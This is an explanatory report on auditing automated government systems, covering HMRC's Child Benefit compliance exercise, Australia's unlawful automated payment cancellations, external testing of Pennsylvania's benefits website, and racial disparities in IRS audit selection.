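| April 2026 | 14,156 (59%) | 14,100 (59%) | 9,500 | 100 |
| July 2026 | not applicable | 14,400 (61%) | 9,300 | 100 |

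The rate fell from 71% to 59% because HMRC corrected an error in its early counts. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), which summarises a letter Marks wrote in March, explains that HMRC had included people it had screened but never opened an enquiry on. They inflated the number of eligible people but were not among the 23,794. The corrected December rate was 54%, and it rose to 59% by April as HMRC closed more cases.

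The two sets of April figures also differ on ineligible claims. The auditors counted 9,010 (38%), and HMRC counted about 9,500 (40%). The auditors' count excludes 507 people who had asked HMRC to reconsider, whom the auditors treated as undecided. Including them gives 9,517.

Judging the scheme by its closed cases would have been even more misleading. At the end of December, 8% of closed cases were ineligible, compared with 41% at the end of February. Eligible parents who needed the money replied quickly, and HMRC dealt last with the people who did not reply. Marks told the committee in January that the people whose cases were still open had not answered letters or calls and were "deemed to have left the country". Over the next two months, the number of ineligible claims rose from 1,000 to 9,600.

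Most of the ineligible findings therefore probably rest on claimants' failure to reply. That is better evidence here than in Michigan, because someone who has emigrated is unlikely to answer a letter sent to their old address. But it is not proof, and the number of claims found ineligible has since fallen by about 300 as people successfully contested their decisions. HMRC could measure the remaining error by checking school or health records for a random sample of those who never replied.

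### Why the pilot found more ineligible people

The auditors compared the pilot with the rollout by calculating what share of the matches HMRC investigated were ineligible claims. The investigated matches included those cleared by the payroll check.

| Outcome, as of April 2026 | Pilot | Rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
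| Cleared by payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Undecided | 0 | 628 (3%) |
| All matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |

HMRC says the figure fell from 54% to 38% because the department became more lenient. Once the complaints began, it let people confirm by telephone that they lived in the UK, without sending documents. It also brought back a simpler payroll check that tended to favour the claimant. The auditors agree that the telephone calls probably lowered the standard of evidence.

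If this explanation is right and the true rate in the rollout was 54%, HMRC must have cleared between 3,000 and 4,000 ineligible people, roughly a quarter of everyone it cleared. Some emigrants may well have lied on the telephone, but it is hard to believe that so many did. The five-year search window could also have lowered the rate by catching people who had gone abroad years earlier and long since returned.

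The pilot's 54% may be too high as well, since it includes people who did not reply. The obvious test is to ask a random sample of the people cleared by telephone for the documents the pilot required. Neither HMRC nor the auditors report doing this, and the auditors did not examine individual claims. Neither stage has a reliable reference decision, so it is impossible to say how much of the gap comes from the change in standards.

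The table also shows that using the payroll check at the start would have spared at least 5,327 families, though another 8,829 eligible families would probably still have lost their payments. Tomlinson told Parliament that the true split is uncertain because HMRC cannot fully separate people cleared by the check from people who sent evidence. In its press release, the National Audit Office says that HMRC suspended "over 8000" eligible claimants, which leaves out everyone the later payroll check cleared. The total in the auditors' own table is 14,156.

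### How the fault came to light

HMRC started slowly, opening 200 to 400 enquiries a week in August and early September. A slow start is useful if someone examines the first results before the volume rises. But claimants had a month to reply, and HMRC began expanding after about six weeks, when few of the early cases could have finished.

A jump in phone calls was a warning that something was wrong with the scheme. HMRC handled 132 calls about it in the week of September 15 and 1,131 two weeks later, a more than eightfold rise, while the number of active enquiries not quite tripled. HMRC had expected more calls as it expanded the scheme, and did not recognise the problem until mid-October. It then opened 5,240 enquiries in the week of October 20, the most of any week, before stopping at the end of the month. If it had stopped after the jump in calls, about 14,200 families, or 60% of the total,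 would have kept their payments.

Complaints did not reveal the errors either. HMRC pointed out that complaints about Child Benefit checks had not increased, which is unsurprising because a parent whose payments have stopped will ring to get them back before writing a complaint. HMRC's internal estimate was also well out of date. In mid-November, after it had automatically restored more than 5,000 payments, it told the Cabinet Office that it still expected about 64% of cases to be ineligible, according to documents obtained by The Detail.

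That outlet and the Guardian had been publishing individual families' stories, and members of parliament were passing on constituents' complaints. On November 4, Meg Hillier, who chairs the Treasury Committee, asked a minister in the Commons what data HMRC had relied on (Hansard, *Oral Answers to Questions*, 2025). Two weeks later she called the rollout "cavalier" (Dunton, *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown*, 2025).

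By then HMRC had apologised and trained its temporary staff to do the simplified payroll check. They finished checking the open cases by mid-November. The staff shortage in May had therefore ruled out only the most elaborate version of the payroll check, though it had seemed to rule out any version.

### Savings and harm

HMRC estimates that the rollout saved £60 million, compared with the £128 million it had expected in the first year. The £60 million is about £6,400 for each ineligible claim, or more than four years of payments for one child, so the estimate presumably includes future payments that HMRC would otherwise have made. It also includes any money withheld from eligible people who never replied. Even so, most of the savings are probably real, and they are large for a scheme that opened fewer than 24,000 enquiries.

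The harm is harder to measure because HMRC did not record how long families went without their money. It had closed 76% of the eligible cases by mid-November and 93% by the end of December, so about 1,000 families waited into the new year. Some families told reporters of lost income, demands for repayment and intrusive requests for bank statements and medical records. HMRC noted that it had paid only £3,200 in compensation, to 51 people, but people had to ask for compensation and show a loss, so this figure is a poor measure of how many were harmed.

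HMRC argued that enquiries aimed at suspicious cases are less of a burden than asking every family to reconfirm its eligibility. This is a good reason to use travel data, but not to stop payments before asking any questions. Paying 9,300 ineligible families for one more month would have cost between £1 million and £2 million if they had one or two children each, and HMRC could have tried to recover the money. It could have warned every family before suspending payments and still made most of the £60 million in savings.

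### The restart

HMRC resumed enquiries in March 2026, opening 50 a week at first and 100 a week by late April. A separate team checked every case, and staff rang claimants to ask whether they had understood the letters. HMRC again checks payroll records at the start of the process. It now excludes people in Northern Ireland who travelled to Ireland, as well as children born after the absence, and the Home Office has added ferry and Channel Tunnel records. The initial form has 15 questions, and claimants have a month to reply before HMRC suspends payments.

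By July 27, HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries, so it must have gone well beyond 100 a week. Marks wrote in September that HMRC had ended the special checks and made the scheme part of its normal work. He reported that almost half of the roughly 650 cases closed by then were ineligible, compared with 39% in the first rollout, and took this as a sign that the scheme was still finding many incorrect claims.

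The comparison flatters the new process. HMRC now removes people with UK jobs before it opens an enquiry, whereas the 39% includes them. Taking the 5,327 payroll cases out of the first rollout gives

9,010 / (23,794 − 5,327) = 49%

which is also almost half. The new process spares employed people a needless enquiry, a real improvement, but these figures don't show that it is any better at choosing among the rest. The 650 closed cases are also only 16% of those opened, and the first rollout showed how unrepresentative early closures can be.

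Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, in *HMRC's anti-fraud intervention on child benefit*, is examining how government should manage the risks of trying new methods like this one. Marks expects the savings to fall short of the £350 million forecast over five years, and HMRC wants to make up some of the difference by searching further back in the travel records. It promises to exclude absences that ended before the claim began, and not to investigate anyone twice for the same reason. An untested change to the search window contributed to the problems in 2025, so HMRC should first test the longer window on a random sample, without suspending anyone's payments, and count how many eligible people it flags.

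## Comparing software with the law it applies

Australia's Parliament changed the law so that, from April 2022, officials could choose whether to cancel the payments of job seekers who repeatedly missed their obligations. The software was not updated and went on cancelling payments automatically. By the time the government paused these cancellations in July 2024, it had unlawfully made 985 of them, affecting 964 people.

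An auditor can find this kind of error by comparing the software with the statute, one condition at a time. People outside government can make a similar comparison without seeing the code, by feeding made-up cases into the system and working out independently how the law applies to each.

### From "must" to "may"

Australians on unemployment benefits have to complete tasks such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. The Targeted Compliance Framework, introduced in 2018, sets the penalties for those who don't. Missing a task without a valid reason earns a demerit point, and five demerits can put a person in the "Penalty Zone". There, the first failure costs one week's payment and the second costs two. After the third, the person loses the payment altogether and has to wait four weeks and apply again. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the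 policy and the main computer system, while Services Australia, which pays the benefits, decides on the penalties.

Under the original law, the decision-maker "must" reduce or cancel the payment of someone who has persistently failed to meet their obligations and has no reasonable excuse. The 2022 amendment replaced "must" with "may". After that, the decision-maker also had to consider whether a penalty was the appropriate response, for example when a job seeker missed a morning appointment but turned up later the same day.

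In practice, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), a Services Australia official decided whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the person had none, the official recorded the failure, and the system immediately cancelled the payment. The official did not consider whether cancelling was appropriate, and the software did not check this either.

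DEWR told the Ombudsman that it had intended the amendment to "better reflect existing practice and procedures", and so had planned no changes to the process. That may well have been its intention, but the words Parliament enacted gave officials broad discretion. The department's policy team assumed that its lawyers understood the automation, and the lawyers assumed that the policy team understood the new wording. In April 2021, Services Australia asked about the removal of "must" and said it was "critically important" to meet to discuss this and other questions. After the meeting, DEWR wrote that it understood there would be no effects on Services Australia. Services Australia raised no further concerns, and the bill went to Parliament a month later.

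Australian law allows computer programs to make social security decisions, and according to the Ombudsman's guidance, the courts have not settled whether a person must exercise every discretion. That uncertainty does not help DEWR much here, because neither a person nor the program exercised the discretion.

### Why a sample of cases could look perfect

An auditor could have drawn 100 of the 985 cancellations at random and checked whether each person had failed three times in the Penalty Zone, whether an official had rejected their excuse, and whether the payment had stopped on the right date. All 100 could have passed, because the fault was a missing step, not a wrong date or amount. A larger sample would not have helped, as with the VA's checklist for survivors' claims.

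The auditor's checklist needed another question: who decided that cancellation was appropriate, and why? With it, the auditor could have found the problem from a single file, because that decision was missing from all of them.

DEWR tested whether its software followed its business rules, the detailed instructions that programmers turn into code, but not whether those rules followed the law. Services Australia's reviewers checked whether legislation supported the agency's decisions, but the Commonwealth Ombudsman thought they were unlikely to have caught the fault because the agency assumed that the automated cancellations were lawful. A reviewer working from that assumption would look for departures from the usual process, and these cancellations followed that process exactly.

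Even a better checklist could not have shown how many of the 964 people should have kept their payments. The word "may" permits more than one lawful decision, so there is often no single correct decision to compare with the original. DEWR's later review of the cases is the best available indication. By December 1, 2025, DEWR had made 651 recommendations for compensation totaling A$936,125, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). The average was about A$1,440, or roughly four weeks of the basic payment.

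The other cancellations were not necessarily justified. The Ombudsman found the review unfair because people who wanted to claim more had to track down old information about their own cases, even though the government had made the error. Robodebt had relied on recipients in much the same way. About a quarter of the 964 had a recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness, homelessness or significant caring duties, that an official might have weighed before cancelling a payment. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, compared with 16% of people using the employment service.

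Outside lawyers noticed the fault in September 2023 while advising DEWR on something else. The department took almost six weeks to formally request advice, received a draft in March 2024, and paused the cancellations on July 4. At the average rate of about 37 a month, the system would have cancelled roughly 350 payments between the lawyers' warning and the pause. The Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have stopped in September, but concluded that the department knew enough to act once it had the draft advice. That seems right, because a wrongful cancellation could leave someone with nothing to live on, while a temporary pause would have cost the government a few weeks of benefits for each person.

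### Tracing each condition

To compare a system with its statute, an auditor breaks the relevant section into conditions. For each one, they look for the policy that interprets it, the business rule that applies the policy, and the code that carries out the rule. If an official, rather than the software, applies the condition, the auditor looks for the screen where the official records the answer and checks that the software waits for it.

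For the provision behind the 964 cases, the first and last links are enough to reveal the gap.

| What the law has required since 2022 | Matching step in the process |
|---|---|
| The person has persistently failed to meet obligations | The person commits a third failure in the Penalty Zone |
| The person has no reasonable excuse | A Services Australia official decides and records the answer |
| The decision-maker chooses whether to cancel | None: the system cancels as soon as the official records the failure |

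The auditor then works in the opposite direction, starting from the code and looking for the legal basis of each rule. This can reveal rules that have none, such as the unauthorised income and asset limits in Colorado's Medicaid software. An auditor who traced only from the law to the code would miss these rules, because no section of the law corresponds to them.

The comparison has to be repeated whenever the statute or the software changes. A useful trace records which version of the statute each software rule implements, so that when Parliament amends a section, the agency can look up every rule that depends on it. If DEWR had kept such a record, it could have traced the change from "must" to "may" directly to the automatic cancellation.

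When an agency stops using a power, its software also has to be changed. On September 24, 2024, DEWR paused another type of cancellation, for people who failed to meet a "reconnection requirement" within four weeks. Between October and December, the system still cancelled 45 people's payments under that provision. A daily count of these cancellations would have revealed the error immediately, since the correct number was zero.

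### What Deloitte found in the rules

DEWR hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the whole framework. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found no comprehensive documentation connecting the legislation to the software. IT staff had often written changes directly into the code without updating the business rules or consulting the policy and legal teams. To find out why the system had penalised someone, staff had to reconstruct the case from technical records.

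Deloitte's reviewers traced 368 business rules by hand, in both directions.

| Result | Rules | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fully met | 83 | 23% |
| Partially met | 192 | 52% |
| Not met | 62 | 17% |
| No evidence | 31 | 8% |

"Not met" covers both rules with no support in law or policy and rules that the reviewers couldn't find in the code, so this result doesn't show that 77% of the rules were unlawful. The department's documents also mixed rules about job seekers with rules that merely keep the software running, which may have no obvious counterpart in a statute. Deloitte warns that poor documentation made the exercise partly subjective and that the results are qualitative.

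Still, the software did not fully meet some rules that directly concerned legal requirements, and Deloitte found no other mechanism that met those requirements. These faults should be repaired first. For each one, DEWR could check whether it can stop or reduce a payment and, if so, search for everyone it has affected.

An auditor could also start with one of the department's own documents, which lists 41 key decisions. The computer makes 30 of them entirely by itself and substantially influences another seven. The auditor could compare each of the 41 with the wording of the law. If the law leaves a decision to someone's judgement but the computer makes it alone, that decision needs a lawyer's attention. With only 41 entries, this first check might take a few days.

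DEWR had to reissue the review. The version of September 26, 2025 replaced one dated July 4 and corrected faulty citations and errors in the summary of *Amato*, the court case that ended averaging under Robodebt. The note announcing the changes does not attribute the errors to AI or any other cause. According to the note, the corrections do not affect the findings. This is plausible for the main result, because the comparison of rules with code doesn't depend on academic references. But misdescribing a leading case is a serious lapse in a review of whether software follows the law. The incident suggests that somebody should also check an auditor's claims against their sources before publication.

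### An error rate below 0.01%

Deloitte also reported a "very low detected error rate" of less than 0.01%, and argued that this rate did not justify suspending the whole framework. The figure is based on three software faults, which were separate from the missing discretion. DEWR had found that two defects present since 2018 had harmed 1,165 people, an attempted repair had harmed another 73, and a third fault had harmed 88, for a total of 1,326.

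The system handles about 640,000 cases a month. (The corrected review still gives this number in one place as "per quarter average per month".) Deloitte seems to have divided the 1,326 people by all the cases processed over five years:

1,326 / (640,000 × 60) = 0.0035%

This counts a job seeker who stays on benefits for a year 12 times, and includes months in which there was no reason for the system to penalise them. Dividing by a single month's caseload would give 0.2%, about 60 times as high. The share of penalties that were wrong would be more useful. All 985 cancellations under the provision that Parliament changed were unlawful, but the 1,326 does not include any of them on that ground.

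The numerator is also doubtful because DEWR found these faults by reacting to problems, and nobody had checked a random sample of penalties for others. Deloitte compares the result with human error rates of 5% to 6.5%, but those rates come from research on tasks such as building spreadsheets, where researchers actively searched for mistakes. Deloitte concedes that its figure obscures deeper problems with the framework.

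The date of discovery is uncertain. Deloitte reports that the first defects went undetected for more than five years, until July 2023. The Commonwealth Ombudsman reports that in April 2020 DEWR's IT team had already identified an error affecting the same estimated 1,165 people. If so, the department's tests had worked, but nobody acted on the result for three years.

### Restarting the penalties

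By August 2026, DEWR had kept the disputed penalties paused for up to two years. DEWR's *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* announced that the powers would return in stages, and the department's secretary promised to resume each one only once she was satisfied that the decisions and the software would comply with the law. According to DEWR, two powers returned on October 26. One lets it cancel payments to people who miss the four-week reconnection deadline, and the other lets it suspend payments to people who refuse work. The power behind the 964 cases is still paused, and People Matters reports that DEWR expects to restore it in the first quarter of 2027.

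The restart could affect many more payments than the small number that were cancelled unlawfully. The Antipoverty Centre's *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (2026), a joint statement with four other groups, claims that the government cancelled more than 80,000 payments in one year under the rules that have now returned. The groups, which sit on DEWR's reference group for the framework, object that DEWR has not adequately shown how its new process will prevent unfair and unlawful decisions.

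DEWR could answer much of this objection by publishing the trace for each power it restores, with the statutory conditions, the matching rules and the tests it ran. Parliament tried to secure something similar in 2022 by requiring the department's secretary to set binding protections for people using digital employment services, including natural justice and transparency. More than three years later, the secretary had not set any. DEWR had drafted the protections but postponed them after the Robodebt inquiry so that they would match the government's wider plans for automated decisions.

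### Testing a benefits website from outside

Deloitte's reviewers could read the code and interview the people who maintained it, but most outsiders can do neither. In Pennsylvania, however, anyone could use a state website called "Do I Qualify?", which predicted whether a household was eligible for five kinds of public benefit. The website gave advice rather than official decisions, but a wrong "no" could discourage a family from applying and would leave no record for them to appeal.

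Escher and Banovic (2020), in *Exposing Error in Poverty Management Technology*, tested the site without its source code, which the state had refused to release. They built 68,983 model households from census survey data on Pennsylvanians. The survey lacked some details the website asked for, such as a household's total assets, so they estimated these with statistical models trained on other surveys. They wrote a script that filled in the online form for each household and saved the answers.

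Separately, a researcher with degrees in law and computer science read hundreds of pages of statutes and policy manuals and translated the eligibility rules into a second program. The researchers ran the same households through it and looked for possible errors wherever the two programs gave different answers.

The website asked too few questions to determine whether some of the benefit rules were met. For the benefits affected, the researchers wrote both a strict and a generous version of their program.

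| Benefit | Eligible according to the website | Eligible according to the independent program |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidised child care | 0 | 3,198 to 4,641 |
| Free or cheaper school meals | 4,230 | 3,310 |
| Food assistance (SNAP) | 21,071 | 21,568 to 26,945 |

The child care result is the clearest. The website rejected every household, so the result does not depend on which version of the rules is more accurate. To rule out a fault in their own script, the researchers entered ten of the eligible households by hand, and the website rejected all ten.

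For school meals, the website made errors in both directions, which the totals alone would not show. It found 4,230 households eligible, while the independent program found 3,310, and the two agreed on 3,291. The website accepted 939 households that the independent program rejected. One family of five that it accepted had an income of $828,500, when the limit was $55,815. The website also missed 19 households that the independent program accepted. Sixteen of them included foster children, who qualify whatever the family's income, but the website had no question about foster children.

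For SNAP, everyone the website accepted was also eligible under both versions of the program. The website missed at least 497 eligible households, or 2.3%, under the strict version. The number rises to 5,874, or 22%, under the generous version, but that version ignores an income test that the website didn't ask enough questions to apply. The true figure for these households is probably in between.

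The researchers also compared the website's answers on cash assistance and health coverage with the manuals. The website rejected grandparents raising grandchildren, although the children could qualify for cash assistance even if the grandparents earned too much. It also sent people over 65 to the private health insurance marketplace instead of Medicare, the federal programme for their age group.

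### What a disagreement proves

A disagreement does not show which program is wrong. Pennsylvania's cash assistance manual still described a benefit that the state had abolished on August 1, 2019, a month before the researchers collected their data. If they had coded the manual as written, their program would have accepted people for a benefit that no longer existed, and the website would have looked wrong for refusing them. Auditors have to compare the website's answer with the law in force on the day of the test.

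Two programs can agree and both be wrong, since two programmers can misread the same sentence. For SNAP, a household means people who buy food and cook together, but the website did not explain this. The researchers' program also treated everyone at an address as one household, so two flatmates who cook separately could get the same wrong answer from both programs. As with human reviewers, it helps if the people who write the second program have not seen the first one's interpretation.

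The percentages also describe model households, not the people who used the website. The sample included wealthy families who would never look for benefits. Nobody knows how many real users gave up after a wrong answer, and Escher and Banovic acknowledge that this needs more research. Their method is much better at showing that a rule is wrong, with an example anyone can check, than at counting the people harmed.

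Testing only realistic households may also miss rare situations. The website allowed up to 20 people in a household, each with several answers, so nobody could test every combination. An auditor should add scenarios at the edges of each rule. For the age limit that a programmer miscoded as "over 60", the ages to test are 59, 60 and 61.

The agency should keep these scenarios and run them again after every change to the software. The faulty repair that harmed 73 Australian job seekers went unnoticed for six months. Deloitte found that DEWR had neglected such repeat tests, although its own policies required them.

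### Tests that need no right answer

Working out the correct benefit for thousands of households takes a lot of legal work. An auditor can avoid some of it by testing how two answers relate to each other. If a household's income rises and nothing else changes, for example, most means-tested benefits should fall or stay the same. If B(x) is the benefit at income x, then for any increase d,

B(x + d) ≤ B(x)

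Software testers call this metamorphic testing. Take the invented benefit from the Robodebt example, A$600 a fortnight minus 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$200. A programmer has written a separate rule for incomes above A$1,000 and mistakenly typed 40 cents. At an income of A$1,000, the software still pays the correct A$200, but at A$1,010 it pays

600 − 0.4 × (1,010 − 200) = A$276

Someone who earns A$10 more receives A$76 more in benefit. The tester can see that something is wrong without knowing whether the right figure is 40 cents or 50 cents.

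Escher and Banovic used a comparison of this kind to diagnose one of the SNAP errors. In one model family, the parents earned $39,000 and their 16-year-old son earned $5,000. The law excludes the earnings of a schoolchild of that age who lives with a parent, so only the parents' $39,000 should have counted toward the income limit of $41,200. The website rejected the family but accepted it when a researcher changed the son's income to zero, so it must have been counting his earnings.

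The researchers also tested a question on the website that asked women and girls seeking cash assistance whether they had had an operation that prevents pregnancy. They found no cash assistance rule that required the question. They submitted 9,074 households in which a member had had such an operation, then resubmitted them without the operation, and every prediction stayed the same. The website apparently had no reason to ask this intrusive question.

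A similar test might have caught the Australian fault that harmed 88 people. The system moved these job seekers towards penalties even after their fifth demerit had been removed. It should treat a job seeker whose fifth demerit has been removed the same as one who never received it, so any difference in treatment would have revealed the error.

The relation has to come from the law, because intuition can be wrong. Pennsylvania's child care subsidy generally requires parents to work, so a parent with no wages can become eligible by starting to earn. A tester who assumed that higher income never helps an applicant would report a false error. A system can also satisfy every such relation and still be badly wrong. The Pennsylvania website refused child care to everyone, so a higher income never turned a refusal into an approval, and only the independent program exposed the mistake.

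### Writing the law as code

The researchers' second program was a small example of a more ambitious idea, writing a statute as code that people can run. A government could publish such code beside the text of a benefits law and update it with each amendment. Anyone could then calculate what a household is entitled to under the law and compare the result with the agency's.

Writing the code can itself expose problems. A threshold is easy to code because a family below the limit qualifies and a family above it does not. But a programmer who reached the words "the Secretary may determine" in the Australian statute would have no condition to write, and would have to ask who decides and on what grounds. DEWR's lawyers and policy staff needed to discuss those questions in 2021.

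Official code risks becoming a substitute for the law. Whoever writes it has to choose an interpretation wherever the law is unclear, and users may not notice the choice. If the agency's own system ran on the published code, comparing the two would not reveal a misreading of the law, because the same misreading would appear in both. Courts and independent auditors would still have to start from the statute.

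### What access to the code adds

Outsiders can find errors without seeing the source code. Escher and Banovic did so in Pennsylvania, and campaigners in Spain found an error in BOSCO, the government software that decides who gets a discount on electricity bills. But outside testers see only the results of the cases they think to submit. With the code, they could look for conditions nobody would guess and run far more cases on their own computers without slowing down a public website. Escher and Banovic estimate that they could have verified trillions of cases if they had had the code.

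Agencies often cite security as a reason for refusing access to their software. That argument has some merit for a fraud model, since people could learn how to avoid detection. It is much weaker for the rules that determine who is entitled to a benefit, because those rules are supposed to be public already and an agency can publish them without releasing passwords or personal data.

Access to the code alone is not enough. Deloitte had the Australian system's code but could not match many rules to the law, because the rules were scattered across several layers of the program with few explanatory notes. An outsider given the same files would probably have struggled more. Code is much more useful with a list of the business rules, the legal source of each rule, the test cases and the dates of changes.

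Some systems also have no public form that outsiders can use to test them. Nobody outside DEWR could invent a job seeker, give her five demerits and see what happened. An agency could solve this by offering a separate copy of its software that accepts invented cases and cannot affect real payments. Welfare lawyers could then test the unusual situations they see in their work without the agency having to reveal anything about its clients.

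### Could outsiders check the aged-care tool?

The tool that sets older Australians' home-care funding would be a good candidate for such tests. The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported on the tool in October 2026 but did not test whether its outcomes were correct.

Outsiders can check a funding assessment tool's results only if its published rules are complete enough. They would need every question that affects the result, the value attached to each answer, the thresholds between funding levels, and the order in which the tool applies its rules. They would also need the answers an assessor recorded for a real person, and that person's consent to use them.

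A simple trial would show whether the published rules are enough to check the tool. Two people could separately apply the rules to the same 50 sets of answers, without seeing the tool's results. If they disagree, the rules are ambiguous or incomplete. If they agree with each other but not with the tool, either the software departs from the rules or the government left something out when it published them, and the government should have to explain which.

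Reproducing the calculation would still not show that someone was getting the right amount of care. In Arkansas, the algorithm correctly applied its rule to an amputee recorded as having "no foot problems". To detect errors like that, a second assessor would have to visit a random sample of people and judge what help they need without knowing the result of their first assessment.

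## US tax audits and Dutch student grants: errors that fall on one group

A system can have a low overall error rate but a high error rate for one group. Suppose software decides 100,000 claims, 5,000 of them from a minority group. If it wrongly refuses 1% of the majority's claims and 20% of the minority's, it makes 950 + 1,000 = 1,950 mistakes, an error rate of just under 2%. An auditor who knew which claimants belonged to the minority would only need to compare the two groups' error rates to find the disparity, as HMRC could have done for Northern Ireland.

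Agencies often have no record of which group a person belongs to. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not ask taxpayers their race, and the Dutch student finance agency does not record where students' families came from. Researchers in both countries still found ways to measure the gap between groups.

Both agencies used software to help choose whom to investigate. Investigating an honest person can lead to a wrong decision, though the investigation is not itself one. When the IRS audits low-income workers who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, it conducts 94% of the audits by post. It usually withholds the refund until the audit ends, and it generally disallows the credit if the taxpayer does not reply.

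### Estimating race from names and addresses

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) analysed 148 million tax returns for 2014 and about 780,000 audits. They used each taxpayer's first name, surname and neighbourhood to estimate the probability that the taxpayer was Black.

In an invented example, 12% of taxpayers are Black, so the odds that a given taxpayer is Black are 0.12 / 0.88, or 0.136. This taxpayer's first name is twice as common among Black people as among others, and the surname three times as common. Black people are also twice as likely as others to live in the neighbourhood. The odds become

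0.136 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 1.64

which is a probability of 1.64 / 2.64, or 62%. Multiplying the figures assumes that names and neighbourhoods are unrelated among people of the same race. That is not quite true, but the estimates came close to the race that voters in North Carolina had reported when registering. The researchers also found similar audit gaps when they used neighbourhood alone.

The researchers could not tell from a probability of 62% whether this person is Black, so they calculated the gap in two ways. Suppose half of all taxpayers each have a 20% probability of being Black and their group's audit rate is 0.6%, while the other half each have an 80% probability and their group's audit rate is 1.2%.

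The first method counts each taxpayer as partly Black and partly not, according to their estimated probability of being Black. The audit rate for Black taxpayers is 0.2 × 0.6% + 0.8 × 1.2% = 1.08%. The rate for others is 0.72%, so the estimated gap is 0.36 percentage points. This estimate is correct if Black and other taxpayers with the same estimated probability of being Black face the same audit rate. If the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than others with the same probability, the true gap is larger.

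The second method draws a straight line through the two audit rates and extends it to probabilities of 0% and 100%. It gives rates of 0.4% and 1.4%, a gap of one percentage point. This estimate is correct if race alone explains why the second half has more audits. If taxpayers in that half are also poorer, and the IRS audits poorer people of every race more often, the true gap is smaller.

When both distortions are present, the true gap lies between the two results. Elzayn and colleagues matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records and found both distortions. They concluded that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, a gap of 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points.

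Most of the gap involved the Earned Income Tax Credit, which about 31 million households receive. Black taxpayers claim it more often than others, and the IRS audits its claimants more often than other people, but this explained only about a fifth of the gap. Roughly 70% arose because the IRS audited Black claimants more often than other claimants, though other ways of dividing up the gap put that share between 32% and 83%. By the first, more cautious method, the IRS audited 3.00% of Black claimants and 1.04% of others. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Looking for Tax Money in All the Wrong Places* reports that Black taxpayers made 21% of the claims and faced 43% of the audits.

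### The cases nobody investigated

The IRS selects most of these returns automatically and does not use race, so it could argue that Black claimants make more errors. Ordinary audits cannot test this argument because of the selective labels problem. In this invented example, an agency has investigated ten times as many people in one group as in the other.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated, claim wrong | 200 | 20 |
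| Investigated, claim correct | 800 | 80 |
| Not investigated, claim wrong | ? | ? |
| Not investigated, claim correct | ? | ? |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The agency has found ten times as many wrong claims in group A only because it investigated that group ten times as often. The yield, the share of investigations that find something wrong, is 20% in both groups. Equal yields do not show that the groups are equally honest, because the agency did not choose typical people to investigate. Without more evidence, the share of wrong claims in group B could be anything from 0.2% to 99.2%.

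Random investigations provide data on people who would otherwise not be investigated. The IRS audits a random sample of taxpayers each year to estimate how much tax goes unpaid, and it checks their returns almost line by line. Elzayn and colleagues pooled nearly 72,000 of these audits from five years. They treated the credit claimants among them as a small population whose true tax was known, and simulated different ways of choosing 1.45% of claimants to audit, which matches the actual audit rate for claimants.

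| How the IRS chooses claimants | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual selection in 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest actual overclaims of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted underpayment of any tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest actual underpayment of any tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The IRS audited Black claimants more often than other claimants who had underpaid by similar amounts. If it had known in advance who had underpaid most and audited those people, it would have audited Black claimants at less than half the rate of others. Differences in underpayment therefore cannot explain the gap in audit rates.

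The argument works better for overclaimed credits, which the main selection programme is designed to find. The random audits found a wrongly claimed child or other dependant on about 27% of Black claimants' returns and 16% of others'. Family structure may explain part of this difference. Marriage rates are lower among Black Americans, and an unmarried person generally can't claim a partner's child even if they help support the child.

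But a perfect search for overclaimed credits would have produced a gap of only 1.08 points, just over half the actual 1.96. Prediction errors may account for some of the rest. The IRS uses birth records to check who can claim a child, and the father's name is missing more often from the records of children on Black taxpayers' returns.

### Whether, how much and of what

A model that selects tax returns for audit can predict whether a return contains an error or how large the error is in dollars. Suppose one return has an 80% chance of a $3,000 overclaimed credit. Another has a 30% chance of unreported business income, which would mean $20,000 in underpaid tax, including $2,000 in overclaimed credits. A model that predicts whether there is an error selects the first return. A model that predicts the total underpayment selects the second, because its expected underpayment is $6,000, compared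 with $2,400 for the first. A model that predicts only the amount of overclaimed credits selects the first, because the expected amount for the second is only $600.

Elzayn and colleagues found no evidence that selecting audits based on whether claimants underpaid, rather than how much, substantially affected the racial gap. The type of underpayment mattered much more. The claimants who owed the most had typically hidden so much business income that they appeared poor enough for the credit, and they were disproportionately not Black.

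The IRS has a practical reason to concentrate on credits. Auditing a claimant with substantial business income costs about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants. If the IRS targeted total underpayment instead, the share of audited claimants with substantial business income would rise from 3% to 93%, and the average audit would cost roughly ten times as much. Each audit would also detect more unpaid tax, about $10,200 on average, compared with $6,000 when the model predicts overclaimed credits. The extra tax far exceeds the extra cost, but an agency with a fixed budget could afford only about a tenth as many of these audits. When the researchers held the share of business returns constant, targeting total underpayment still selected a smaller share of Black claimants than the IRS actually did.

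Congress does not require the IRS to put overclaimed credits ahead of other unpaid tax, so the agency could change its target without a new law. In 2023 it announced that it would study whether it could audit more business income by post, which would be cheaper. The researchers' data end with returns for 2018, but repeating the calculation on more recent returns would show whether the gap has narrowed since.

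### The Dutch risk profile

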